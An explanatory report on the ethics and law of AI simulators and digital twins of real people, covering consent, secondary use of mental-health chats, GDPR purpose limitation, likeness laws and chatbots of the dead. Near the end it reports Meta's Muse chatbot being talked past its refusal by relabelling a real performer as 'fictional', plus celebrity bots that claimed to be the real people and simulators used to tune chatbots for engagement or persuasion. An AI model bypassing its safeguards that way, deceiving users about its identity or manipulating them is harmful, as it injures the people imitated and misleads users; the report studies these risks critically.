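Dementia poses a different problem because people who lose the capacity to consent usually do not regain it. Some of the elderly participants in Hosseini and colleagues' twin study already had low scores on a test of cognition. A person in that position might validly agree to a twin and later become unable to understand that it exists or ask anyone to delete it, at a time when the twin also resembles them least.

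### Children

Under the GDPR, children can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, or from as young as 13 in countries that have lowered the limit. Below that age, a parent must agree. The UK's limit is 13. In the US, online services that are aimed at children, or that know a user's age, must get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13.

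Parental consent works badly for mental-health chats, because asking a parent for permission to train a simulator on a child's chats could reveal that the child had sought help. The GDPR's preamble exempts counselling services offered directly to children from parental consent, presumably because some children need help with problems at home. Training a simulator is not counselling, so the exemption probably does not cover it.

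Companies could at least explain their privacy policies in terms a child can follow. The mental-health app Wysa, for example, links to a child-friendly version in its *Global Privacy Policy* (2017, last revised June 2026). Age restrictions would go further, and 78% of the more than 2,000 members surveyed by the American Psychiatric Association (2026) supported them for AI chatbots. Age limits protect children's data only if companies enforce them. Otherwise, companies will treat data from teenagers who lie about their age as adult training data.

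### What people think of being simulated

Surveys show widespread unease about health data and AI, but few cover imitation. WUFT (2026), a public broadcaster in Florida, reported that 77% of Americans in one poll worried about how AI systems would store and use their health information. In another, 11% were open to using AI for mental-health care. Both results concern AI in general, so they are weak evidence of how many people would refuse a specific, well-explained request.

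Interviews suggest that some patients care a great deal about disclosure. In *I Don't Trust AI* (2026), college-aged counselling clients wanted clear informed consent to any use of AI, and one would leave a counsellor who used it in connection with her sessions. The advisory council members also agreed strongly (4.48 out of 5) that all patients should know how AI is used, but they were nearly neutral about needing an opt-out (3.33). They were asked about AI in healthcare, where opting out could mean losing a useful tool, and they might want more control over a model that imitates them.

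Hlynsson, Vernmark and colleagues (2026) came closer to the question in *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment*, although they asked therapists. They analysed written responses from 808 Swedish psychologists and psychology students to two imagined uses of AI. The first, a digital twin of the psychologist that would talk to clients between sessions, raised questions about authorship and responsibility. Respondents were more enthusiastic about the second, a set of virtual patients for training.

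The difference may partly reflect who was being imitated. The description of virtual patients mentioned no real person's records, so respondents had no reason to consider whether a patient would object. Hlynsson and colleagues also interviewed 11 patients who had used an AI assistant during treatment, and these patients valued its privacy. That assistant encrypted conversations locally and kept no central log, unlike an app that trains on its users' chats.

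None of these surveys or interviews covers what users of a mental-health chatbot think about a model that imitates them. It is therefore unknown whether most of these users would object, and developers can't infer their consent from general support for AI research.

### The minimally viable permissibility principle

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a principle for "digital duplicates", which they define as partial, at least semi-autonomous recreations of real people. The principle sets five conditions, intended to be acceptable to people with different moral views. If a duplicate meets all five, they consider it permissible to create and use, though not necessarily wise.

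| Condition | What it requires | A mental-health simulator like DIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person knows who is copying them and why, can try the duplicate before release, and can withdraw | Doubtful if users agreed only to research on their data |
| Positive value | At least some benefit that others could recognize | Met if testing makes the chatbot safer |
| Transparency | People who interact with the duplicate know what it is | Easy to meet in internal tests |
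| Mitigation | Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks | Depends on who can reach the prompts and weights |
| No need for the real person | The situation does not call for the person's own presence | Met for testing, but not for deciding what users want |

Danaher and Nyholm exclude artificial characters that draw on many people without representing anyone in particular. DIAL's shared adapter resembles such a character, but each session starts from one person's history, so it seems reasonable to apply the consent condition to that person.

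A preview would be the biggest change from an ordinary research form, because it would let people object to a likeness they find wrong or humiliating. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), crowd workers judged digital twins of themselves, and 60.7% said the twin's recommendations often matched their choices. Previews are practical for a handful of twins, but a company with 100,000 users would do better to offer them only on request, since many users would find it painful to read invented confessions in their own style.

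Danaher and Nyholm expect mitigation to be the hardest condition to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. The leaks and extraction attacks on language models support this expectation. They also say their conditions are sufficient but may not all be necessary, so a simulator that fails one is not automatically wrong. This makes the principle more useful for approving clear cases than for settling disputed ones.

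In *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, Fenwick and Jurcys (2025) object that the principle leaves out data ownership and enforcement. They want personal data to be private by default and people to control any digital twin of themselves. Jurcys co-founded a personal data company, so he has a commercial interest in that approach. Ownership would do little to protect a user who feels unable to refuse, since people can sign away what they own.

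*Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) bases its framework on harm and proportionality. It treats permission to use someone's information as one of several supporting values, whose weight varies with the setting. This approach could allow a low-risk internal test that a strict consent rule would block. It also gives developers more room to decide that their purpose outweighs a vulnerable person's doubtful consent, so someone independent should make that judgment.

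### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simulator meant to serve the person it imitates. The paper opens with the case of a 26-year-old woman in a vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She had left no written instructions, and her husband and parents disagreed about whether she would want to be kept alive. In such cases doctors usually ask relatives to choose as the patient would have, but research suggests that relatives often guess wrong.

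An earlier proposal was to predict a patient's choice from the preferences of demographically similar people. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own values. Earp and colleagues instead proposed a personalized patient preference predictor (P4), a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own words, such as emails, blog posts and answers to questions about treatment. It would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to decide, and how strongly they held these preferences.

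Ideally, people would agree to a P4 while they had capacity and choose which records it could use. For patients who never had the chance, Earp and colleagues list four options: ask a surrogate, use only public information, proceed without consent, or not use a P4. They do not recommend one, but they say hospitals should initially follow existing law and ethics.

Marchegiani (2026) makes the strongest objection in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the records show what the patient wanted, relatives and doctors can read them, along with the date and circumstances. Fine-tuning discards that context, so a bitter joke may count as much as a considered wish. If the records don't show what the patient wanted, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people and presents the result in the patient's style. Marchegiani proposes that software find and quote the patient's relevant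 statements, and that relatives and doctors make the decision.

In Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the P4's proponents reply to many of its critics:

- **Accuracy:** A prototype by other researchers predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, about as well as typical estimates for human surrogates or better. It used different machine-learning methods, so it does not show that fine-tuning on a patient's words would work.
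- **Authenticity:** People present a flattering version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues answer that people may also do this when they discuss future care with a doctor, and that patients could exclude their posts.
- **Privacy:** A hospital could run the model on its own computers. This keeps the patient's emails from outside companies, though not from everyone in the hospital.
- **Reasons:** A P4 could support its prediction by citing, for example, an old email about a relative's stroke. But a language model can invent such an email, so someone would have to check the original, which is close to what Marchegiani proposes.

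Marchegiani's two cases don't fully cover the many records that contain weak clues, such as a fear of dependence or a strong religious faith, which suggest a preference without stating it. A model might combine these clues better than a tired relative would. But the survey twins missed most of what was distinctive in people's views, so there is little reason to be confident that it would. Until a P4 does better on medical choices, retrieving the patient's own statements seems the safer use of the records.

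Neither approach can detect a later change of mind. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Relatives and written instructions can also miss such a change, but a fluent answer in the patient's voice may make the mistake harder to notice.

### The danger of leaving vulnerable people out

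A developer could avoid doubtful consent by excluding anyone who is young, confused or in crisis. The simulator would then imitate calmer, more trusting users, and a chatbot tested with it could pass its tests and still fail the people it is most likely to hurt. Kwesi and colleagues note that mental-health data come disproportionately from people willing to share them, which may leave out marginalized groups. Zhu and colleagues warn that simulators trained on real conversations may carry over biases that disadvantage some groups.

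This is a strong reason to include vulnerable people in testing, but a weaker reason to use their private chats without good consent. Li and colleagues found safety failures in long AI conversations with simulated vulnerable users. They built their simulator, SimAI, starting from published case reports instead of chat logs. Developers could use similar simulators for the riskiest situations and ask people who have recovered from a crisis to contribute their sessions. Developers would still need to check that these tests find the failures real users encounter.

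### One-time, renewed and surrogate consent

One-time consent takes little effort and rarely interrupts anyone, but it assumes that the person, the purpose and the company will stay much the same. When the companion chatbot company Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, it held a vast collection of intimate conversations, some with very young users. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, warns that these data may now be sold or licensed to others. Trusting the original company does not mean a user has agreed to trust a buyer.

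Renewed consent works better when such changes occur, and Danaher and Nyholm require it whenever the form or use of a duplicate changes. Asking too often would teach people to click without reading, so it makes more sense to ask after particular events, such as a change of owner, recovery from a crisis, a child's coming of age or a diagnosis of dementia. If a user doesn't answer, the company should stop using their history, since silence may mean they are ill.

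Surrogate consent is sometimes the only kind available, but relatives who misjudge a patient's treatment preferences may also misjudge the patient's wishes about privacy. Relatives may also have their own interests at stake, because the emails used to train a P4 could be about them. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

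A surrogate has a better case for approving a personalized patient preference predictor (P4), which is meant to carry out the patient's wishes, than a commercial simulator that offers the patient nothing. For people who expect to lose capacity, the best arrangement is probably to record their own instructions early and name someone who can stop the simulator but cannot extend its use. If the person later objects, even without fully understanding why, the operator should stop the simulator.

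## Secondary use of the data and of the simulator

Secondary use means using data, or a model built from it, for a purpose other than the one the data was collected for. It often happens in small steps that each seem reasonable to the people taking them. One of the best-documented examples predates today's simulators and comes from Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message.

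### From a crisis line to customer service software

A founding board member, danah boyd, described the charity's decisions in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022). It had to store conversations so that counsellors could hand them over and texters could return to them later. It then found further uses for them:

1. Supervisors reviewed conversations to help counsellors improve.
2. The charity used past conversations to train new counsellors.
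3. It analysed messages to decide whom to answer first at busy times.
4. It gave outside researchers limited access to scrubbed data.
5. It shared scrubbed data with Loris.ai, a for-profit company that the charity's founder had started and in which the charity held a stake.

The terms of service allowed these uses, but boyd knew that nobody in crisis would read them and does not regard accepting them as consent. The board refused to sell data outright, although insurers and others wanted it. It agreed to the Loris arrangement partly for the possible income, but boyd was drawn to it because teaching more people a counsellor's skills might reduce the need for a crisis line.

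The board had approved the sharing only for training models that would improve mental health more broadly. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Loris used the data to develop AI that helps customer service agents understand the sentiment in chats. Soon after Politico reported on the arrangement in January 2022, the charity ended it and asked Loris to delete the data. In hindsight, boyd would have voted against the sharing.

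The counselling company BetterHelp used data from care for advertising, with no research stage in between. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp gave Facebook the email addresses of people who had been in therapy so that Facebook could find similar people and show them BetterHelp's ads. This brought in tens of thousands of paying users. BetterHelp also set no limits on how recipients used the health information, so they could use it for their own research and development. The FTC's final order banned the company from sharing health data for advertising.

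### What a simulator adds

A dataset records what people said, but a company can use a simulator to predict how they would react to something new, such as a price rise or a chatbot that sounds hurt when they leave. Normally the company would have to ask users or try the change on them. With a simulator it can get an answer in minutes, and users have no obvious opportunity to object.

With a simulator, the company can also replay an event that happened only once, such as a user's worst evening, with a thousand different chatbot replies and keep the one that works best. A single case can also yield many training examples. Li and colleagues derived 18,576 from 516 psychotherapy cases, or 36 per case.

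Copying the simulator is also easier to overlook than copying the data. A team can pass a fine-tuned adapter to another department without moving any transcripts, so controls that track transcripts would not detect the transfer.

### Purpose limitation and the compatibility test

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later uses that are incompatible with those purposes. This rule is called purpose limitation. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility, which the Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects’ data and GDPR* sets out:

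- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context, especially the relationship between the person and the organization
- the nature of the data, including whether they are sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation

In a 2023 ruling quoted in Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, the Court of Justice required a "concrete, coherent and sufficiently close link" between the purpose for which data was collected and the purpose of its new use. The new use must also respect people's legitimate expectations.

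The next table applies these rules to a company that collected chats to provide mental-health support. The results are estimates and assume the company did not rely on consent when it collected the chats.

| New use | Main consideration | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff review chats to improve the support | Close link to the original purpose | Compatible |
| A university studies the chats | The law favours genuine research with safeguards | Compatible |
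| The company builds a simulator to test its chatbot | Close link, but few users expect to be imitated | Uncertain |
| The simulator trains a sales chatbot | Almost no link to care | Probably incompatible |
| An insurer predicts whether a user will follow treatment | Serious consequences for the user | Almost certainly incompatible |
| An advertiser tests messages on simulated users | Turns disclosures made for help into a sales tool | Almost certainly incompatible |

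Even a compatible use needs a legal basis and, for health data, one of the Article 9 conditions.

If the company relied on consent, it has much less room to reuse the data. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection in research, explains that people consent to specified purposes, so widening them later would be unfair. It makes an exception for uses that the law already treats as compatible, such as research. The UK's version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is stricter. Under Article 8A, which the UK Parliament added in 2025, even research is not automatically compatible if an organization collected the data on the basis of consent, and the organization normally has to ask for consent again.

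If regulators accept an adapter as anonymous, purpose limitation does not apply to its later uses. It still applies to every run of a simulator that needs real people's histories in its prompt.

### When product development counts as research

Since the law favours research, companies have a reason to describe product development as research. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft for consultation, lists six signs of genuine research. The work is methodical, follows ethical standards, produces results that others can check, is independent, aims to add to society's knowledge and well-being, and could contribute something new. The EDPB presumes that a project with all six is research.

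One of the Board's examples is a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, undergoes ethical review and publishes the results. This counts as research even if the start-up also profits from the findings. A retailer that analyses its customers to plan its marketing is not doing research.

The DIAL study has most of these signs. Its independence is more debatable because six of the eight authors work for Slingshot, but the Board accepts company research if the team is free to choose its questions and publish its results. Using the same simulator to increase subscriptions would look much more like the retailer's analysis.

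The Digital Omnibus, an EU reform package still under negotiation, would state that research is compatible with the original purpose "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)", according to William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026). The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that this clause, combined with the Commission's broad definition of research, could let companies treat large-scale commercial AI development as research. A later draft from the EU Council presidency keeps automatic compatibility but bases its definition of research on principles similar to the Board's six signs. The Board already interprets current law as exempting research from the compatibility test, so the definition of research probably matters more than the new clause.

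### Recent reuse of chats, surveys and recordings

In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads and posts they see. It said it would not use topics such as health or religion to target ads, and the change did not apply in the EU or the UK at first. This is personalization rather than imitation, but a simulator could use the same conversations to imitate the people who had them.

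Recordings of work meetings raise a similar problem. A lawsuit filed in California in August 2025 accused the transcription company Otter.ai of recording people who were not its customers and using the recordings to train its software without their consent. These are allegations, but they show how one participant's choice of software can lead to everyone else in the meeting being recorded and their speech being used for training.

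Survey researchers have reused their panels more directly. Pew, like Kinzinger and Hartmann, built twins from existing panelists' answers. Someone who joined a panel to give their opinions might not expect a model to generate new ones for them. In dementia care, Hosseini and colleagues describe A-CONECT, a system that trains twins on participants' conversations so that researchers can test conversational strategies at scale. That purpose is much closer to the participants' interests than advertising is, though it is still a different purpose from having the conversations.

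### Cognitive digital twins

In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) argue that data protection law misses part of the problem because it focuses on data and decisions. They define a cognitive digital twin as a changing model of how a particular person thinks, which others use to predict or simulate that person or to act on their behalf.

The main example is Diego, an invented patient with depression and anxiety. His clinic builds a digital twin of him from his therapy transcripts, prescriptions, sleep data and phone use, and tests possible treatments on it before trying them on him. Diego says involving his family would be harmful, but the twin predicts otherwise. An insurer might then use the twin to estimate whether he will follow his treatment.

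A simulator's prediction about a patient could be accurate and still misrepresent him. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a model that correctly predicts that a patient will miss appointments but attributes this to low motivation when the cause is unreliable transport. A clinic that knows the patient might notice the mistake, but an insurer might charge him more because of it. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) similarly warns that organizations may base important decisions on "an illusion of personalization".

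A *shadow twin* is a model of this kind built without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent, for example from purchased data or workplace monitoring. An employer could use one to predict whether someone will support a union. Bonagiri and colleagues propose examining any cognitive twin along five axes:

| Axis | What to establish | A safeguard for Diego |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What the twin may do or approve | The clinic needs new consent and review before any insurance use |
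| Autonomy | Whether it acts or runs simulations unprompted | Clinicians decide when to run a simulation |
| Access and control | Who can see, correct or stop it | He can learn which simulations the clinic runs and who sees the results |
| Accountability | Who answers for harm | Records show whether a prediction changed his treatment |
| Availability | Who can benefit and who can refuse | He can refuse the twin and still receive care |

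One proposal for high-risk digital twins would require separate consent for collecting data, modelling the person, running simulations, intervening, acting for the person, sharing with others and secondary use. Operators would have to enforce the agreed purposes with contracts, access controls and logs. People could challenge a prediction without proving a technical fault, and could have an outdated twin retired. Independent reviewers would examine risky simulations, even those that do not legally count as research.

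Separate consent would address the main weakness in DIAL's opt-in, which covered research in general. Enforcing it would be harder. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest tagging data with its permitted uses, but an adapter trained on thousands of people's sessions does not keep each person's tag. An operator would need to train separate adapters for groups that gave different permissions, or restrict a shared one to uses that everyone accepted. The framework is untested, and Diego's case shows what could happen but not how often.

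### Training for engagement and persuasion

Zhu and colleagues warn that simulators could be misused to train chatbots for engagement or manipulation. This would need little new technique. Slingshot has already trained chatbots on its simulator's output in an unsuccessful attempt to reduce failures, and a company could use much the same process to favour replies that keep simulated users talking.

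Zhu and colleagues' results also show why realism can be useful for this. They measured how closely users and the chatbot matched each other's use of small words such as pronouns and articles, which researchers use to gauge engagement and rapport. Real conversations scored 0.714 on average. Simulated ones scored 0.699 after fine-tuning alone and 0.712 to 0.716 after the adversarial rounds. Matching the real average does not prove that simulated users respond to persuasion as real ones do, since GPT-4o scored 0.729 without any fine-tuning.

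A simulator need not be very accurate to help with persuasion, because a company can test so many messages on it. Suppose the true effects of possible messages vary with a standard deviation of σ, and the simulator's estimates have a correlation of r with those effects. If both follow a normal distribution, the message that scores best in the simulator beats an average message by about

expected gain = r × σ × m

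where m is the average highest value among as many random draws from a standard normal distribution as there are messages. It is 1.54 for 10 messages and 3.24 for 1,000. If σ is 5 percentage points and r is only 0.2, choosing from 1,000 messages persuades about 3.2 more people in every hundred than an average message would. These numbers are invented, and a real attempt could do worse if it found messages that work only on simulated users, but a small gain across millions of people could be worth a lot to an advertiser.

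### Whether de-identified data can harm anyone

Companies often reply that nobody is harmed if the data contain no names. Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* described the data it shared with Loris as "anonymized and scrubbed of personally identifiable information". If nobody can recognize a texter, sharing the messages reveals no one's secrets, and the resulting software might help others.

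That argument depends on the scrubbing, and boyd writes that the charity put contractual limits on researchers because re-identification might still be possible. Even perfect scrubbing only prevents exposure. A chatbot could still learn from a simulator trained on anonymous users which replies make lonely people stay in the conversation, even if the simulated conversations contained no real messages. The company could then use those replies on everyone, including people who refused to share their data.

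The privacy group EPIC also objects that commercial research on crisis messages "crosses an ethical line" however thoroughly an organization removes identifying details. This objection treats such research as a betrayal of confidence even if it has no bad consequences. It does not by itself explain why it would be acceptable to train counsellors on the same messages, which the texters had not explicitly agreed to either. A better explanation is that texters could reasonably expect their conversations to help the next person in crisis, but not to improve customer service software.

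Breaking that expectation can also do harm even if no data leaks. Crisis Text Line says its service works because people trust it, and someone who expects their messages from a crisis to be used to develop a product may decide not to text.

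## Imitating someone who never agreed

People who text a crisis line at least accept its terms of service. Many of the people a simulator imitates or describes have never dealt with its operator. They may be dead or famous, or they may have written to someone who kept the messages.

Data protection law governs the records used to make an imitation, while likeness law governs the imitation that other people see or hear. A chatbot that imitates someone after training on their stolen chats can break data protection law even if it never shows their face. A realistic video of a dead singer can infringe a likeness right even where data protection law no longer covers the singer.

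### Where data protection law stops

The GDPR protects only living people, though member states can make their own rules for the dead. Denmark applies its data protection rules for ten years after a death, and France lets people leave instructions for their data. A company that builds a chatbot from a dead woman's emails still has duties under the GDPR to the living people she wrote to, because the emails also contain their personal data.

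The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities. A man who loads his former girlfriend's messages into a model on his own laptop, and talks to the resulting chatbot alone, probably falls under this exemption. If so, she could not use the GDPR to make him delete it. He would lose the exemption if he put the chatbot online publicly, because the Court of Justice held in 2003 that publishing personal data on an open website is not a household activity. A company that hosted the chatbot for him could not rely on his exemption. In both cases, she could object only after finding out about the chatbot.

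The household exemption doesn't cover an employer that uses old work emails to imitate a former employee. The employer needs a legal basis, and consent is a poor one because few employees feel free to refuse. It could argue that it has a legitimate interest in keeping the person's expertise, but someone who wrote emails to do their job would hardly expect them to be used for a chatbot that imitates them after they resign.

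Public figures have less protection. Their speeches and interviews are personal data, but the GDPR lifts its ban on using sensitive data when people have clearly made that data public themselves. It also requires member states to make exceptions for journalism, scholarship and art where these are necessary to protect free expression.

### People in someone else's messages

Wellyanto and colleagues imitated a man who had agreed to it, but other people had written most of the messages in his history. He chose which conversations were too sensitive to include, so he was deciding for all his contacts what they would mind.

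Deleting everyone else's messages would help, but his own messages would still describe those people, and many of his replies would make no sense without the messages they answer. Asking thousands of contacts for permission is unrealistic. A developer could instead limit the history to conversations with a few close contacts and ask each of them for permission.

People described in therapy-like chats are in a worse position, because the chats often present them as the cause of the user's distress and give only the user's side. A simulator that continues such a chat may invent new accusations against a real ex-husband or mother. Likeness law would not help them, since the simulator doesn't reproduce their face or voice, and they are unlikely to see what it wrote.

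### What likeness laws protect

American states have long recognized a right of publicity. *Is This Real?*, a 2026 guide from the law firm Wiley, describes it as protection against unauthorized commercial use of someone's name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes. Newer laws and bills deal with AI imitations directly.

| Law or bill | Status | What it protects | How long after death | Main remedies |
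|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Name, photograph, likeness and voice, including a simulated voice | 10 years, then as long as commercial use continues | Court orders, damages, profits |
| California's law on replicas of the dead | In force since January 2025 | Voice and visual likeness, if the person's identity had commercial value | 70 years | At least $10,000 in damages |
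| Article 226-8 of France's criminal code | In force, extended to AI in 2024 | Image or words, in audio or visual content | No set term | Fines or prison |
| Denmark's copyright amendment | Bill introduced in October 2026 | Appearance, voice and other physical characteristics, plus artists' performances | 50 years | Removal from platforms |
| US NO FAKES bill | Approved by a Senate committee in June 2026 | Voice and visual likeness | 10 years, renewable up to 70, in the 2025 version | Damages, removal from platforms |

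The ELVIS Act protects a person's name mainly against commercial uses such as advertising, but it protects voice and likeness more widely. It also makes people liable for distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorization. A general-purpose chatbot that can imitate thousands of people probably wouldn't fit that description.

The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right nationwide. Every individual would have the right, and anyone who produced or distributed an unauthorized replica would be liable, according to *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026). The committee voted unanimously for the bill on June 18, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), but both houses still had to approve it. Cogent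 Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that three of the senators raised concerns about free speech.

#### Denmark's amendment

The Danish amendment is not yet law, though many accounts treat it as if it were. Its expected start date has slipped from March 2026 to July and then to the new year. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, was due to introduce the bill on October 8, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

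The culture ministry's earlier *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* shows how the right would work. Nobody could make a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. The draft adds no fine for breaking this rule. Its main purpose is to make such imitations illegal content. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, explains that this would trigger the removal procedures in the EU's Digital Services Act. A chatbot that imitates someone for a single user in private may not count as available to the public.

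Labels could create another gap in protection for people who object to being imitated at all, even when no one is deceived. COMMUNIA (2026), an association that campaigns for the public domain, reports the European Commission's concern that a deepfake carrying the label required by the EU's AI Act might no longer confuse anyone, and might therefore fall outside the Danish protection. French law makes this exception explicit. According to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), the offence applies only if the content's artificial nature is neither obvious nor stated.

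#### Manner and personality

Most of these laws protect a face and a voice, but a text simulator imitates opinions, habits and turns of phrase. The French law mentions a person's words but covers only audio and visual content. None of the five would cover a nameless simulator like DIAL, however closely it followed one user's history.

American judges have sometimes extended the right of publicity beyond a person's name and likeness. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the game-show host Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a wig and gown beside a game board like the one on her show. The court held that the advertisement could violate her right of publicity without using her name or likeness, because viewers would still recognize the reference to her. A similar argument might work against a text chatbot sold as an imitation of a recognizable person. The argument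 would be much harder to make for someone whom only family and friends would recognize.

### The UK Digital Twins Bill

A British proposal comes closest to protecting personality itself. On September 9, 2026, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, proposed banning anyone from creating a person's digital twin without their explicit consent. Her press release for the bill, *Dame Chi Onwurah MP brings to Parliament a ground-breaking bill* (2026), criticizes "stealth-twinning", in which companies use a digital version of someone to target or exploit them.

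Onwurah's briefing, *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, provisionally defines a digital twin as a digital replica or representation of an individual made "to simulate human appearance and/or cognitive performance". The twin must have characteristics such as speech, knowledge, personality, values or preferences. This definition could cover a text simulator. The ban would apply when someone creates the twin, even if nobody else ever sees it.

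Explicit consent would mean the same as in the UK GDPR's rules on sensitive data. Mental-health apps often need such consent already, so the bill would matter more for simulators built from ordinary emails or purchases, where companies can now try to rely on legitimate interests. Children under 13 could not consent. The briefing does not say whether a parent could consent for them. If parents could not, the bill would ban twins of children under 13.

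The proposed exemptions from the consent rule include educational research and imitations of the dead. The research exemption could reopen the dispute over whether building a simulator to test a product counts as research. The exemption for the dead would mean that the rule doesn't cover chatbots of dead relatives.

The proposal may also be too broad. The long title of the UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026) refers to software that uses personal data to model a person's "preferences or behaviours", which could include the software that recommends songs on a music service. Onwurah does want to restrict the profiles that platforms build from likes and purchases, but a recommended playlist hardly needs the same consent as an imitation of someone's personality.

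The bill is unlikely to become law without the government's support, as Howse (2026) notes in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*. It is a Ten Minute Rule Bill, a type MPs use mainly to win a short speaking slot at a busy time of day, according to the Hansard Society's *What is a Ten Minute Rule Bill?*. In September, Parliament listed the bill's next debate for November 13.

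### Role-play of living people

An imitation of a public figure may need no private records. *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) describes how the adult performer Vanniall tested Muse, Meta's AI chatbot, after fans told her they had "practiced" talking to her with chatbots. Muse first summarized her public persona, including her complaint that she often could not get AI deepfakes of herself removed. Posing as a fan, she then asked Muse to play her at a convention.

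Muse at first refused to play a Vanniall who never said no. When she suggested that it research what she does professionally, it refused again and told her, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." But it agreed to create an identical "fictional" version of her, who accepted and escalated every advance. The scene resembled a real convention at which a fan had grabbed Vanniall and tried to pull her towards the bathrooms.

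One performer's test cannot show how often Muse does this, but it does show that a safeguard achieves little if users can get around it by calling the same woman fictional. The harm she feared does not require a leak or a deceived audience, since a fan who rehearses with a compliant imitation knows it is an imitation. Laws against publishing a realistic face or voice would not cover a private text conversation like this.

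Meta had faced a similar dispute the year before. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's platforms hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots that imitated celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson, without their permission. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two "parody" bots of Swift. The bots often insisted they were the real people. Meta deleted about a dozen shortly before Reuters published its report.

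### Chatbots of the dead

CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes start-ups that now build imitations of the dead from their emails, photos and voice recordings. The user is often a grieving relative, but not always. In 2024 Drew Crecente found a chatbot on Character.AI that used the name and yearbook photo of his daughter Jennifer, whose former boyfriend had murdered her in 2006. A stranger had made the chatbot, which presented her as a video game journalist. The company removed it after the family complained.

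A right that passes to heirs could help a family like the Crecentes, though California's would not cover a private person whose identity had no commercial value. Inherited rights do less for the dead themselves. Even if a man hated the idea of becoming a chatbot, his children would hold the right and could authorize one.

Well-meaning relatives may also attribute words to a dead person who never said them. In May 2025 an Arizona judge watched a video in which an AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey, who had been killed in a road-rage shooting, forgave the man who shot him. His sister wrote the words. She had not forgiven the man herself but believed her brother would have. She may well have been right, but a written statement in her own name would have made it clearer whose judgment the court was hearing.

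#### Consent on both sides

Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, researchers at the University of Cambridge, argue in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024) that these services need consent from both the person whose data they use and the person who will talk to the imitation. They support this with three invented cases.

- A woman makes a chatbot of her dead grandmother, who never agreed to it. When the free trial of the premium version ends, the chatbot starts recommending a food delivery service in the grandmother's voice.
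- A dying mother leaves a chatbot for her eight-year-old son. It comforts him at first, then begins to suggest that they will soon meet in person.
- A father secretly buys a 20-year subscription to a chatbot of himself. After his death it sends his adult children messages that one of them does not want, but they cannot cancel his contract.

The father consented fully to being imitated, and the harm fell on the people who received the messages. None of the likeness laws above would help his children. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend limiting these chatbots to adults, telling users clearly that they are talking to an AI, and giving users a dignified way to retire one. They also suggest that services ask customers whether they ever discussed with the dead person how that person wanted to be remembered. Asking would not establish consent, but it could make someone think before uploading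 a parent's emails.

The cases show what could go wrong, but not how often. People have also long objected that the dead cannot be harmed, because they no longer exist to experience anything. Even if that is true, living people care what happens to their names and letters after they die, which is one reason societies enforce wills. Someone who knows that any relative could turn their messages into a chatbot might write less freely now.

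### Parody, biography and mourning

A strict consent rule would forbid a lot of work that most people value. Biographers quote dead people's letters, novelists invent their thoughts, and comedians imitate politicians who would refuse permission. If people could always refuse to be imitated, powerful people would use the rule against their critics.

Denmark's deepfake bill allows satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). A written question to the minister, recorded in the Danish parliament's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, repeats a warning by the think tank Justitia that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", which could leave satirists unsure what they may publish.

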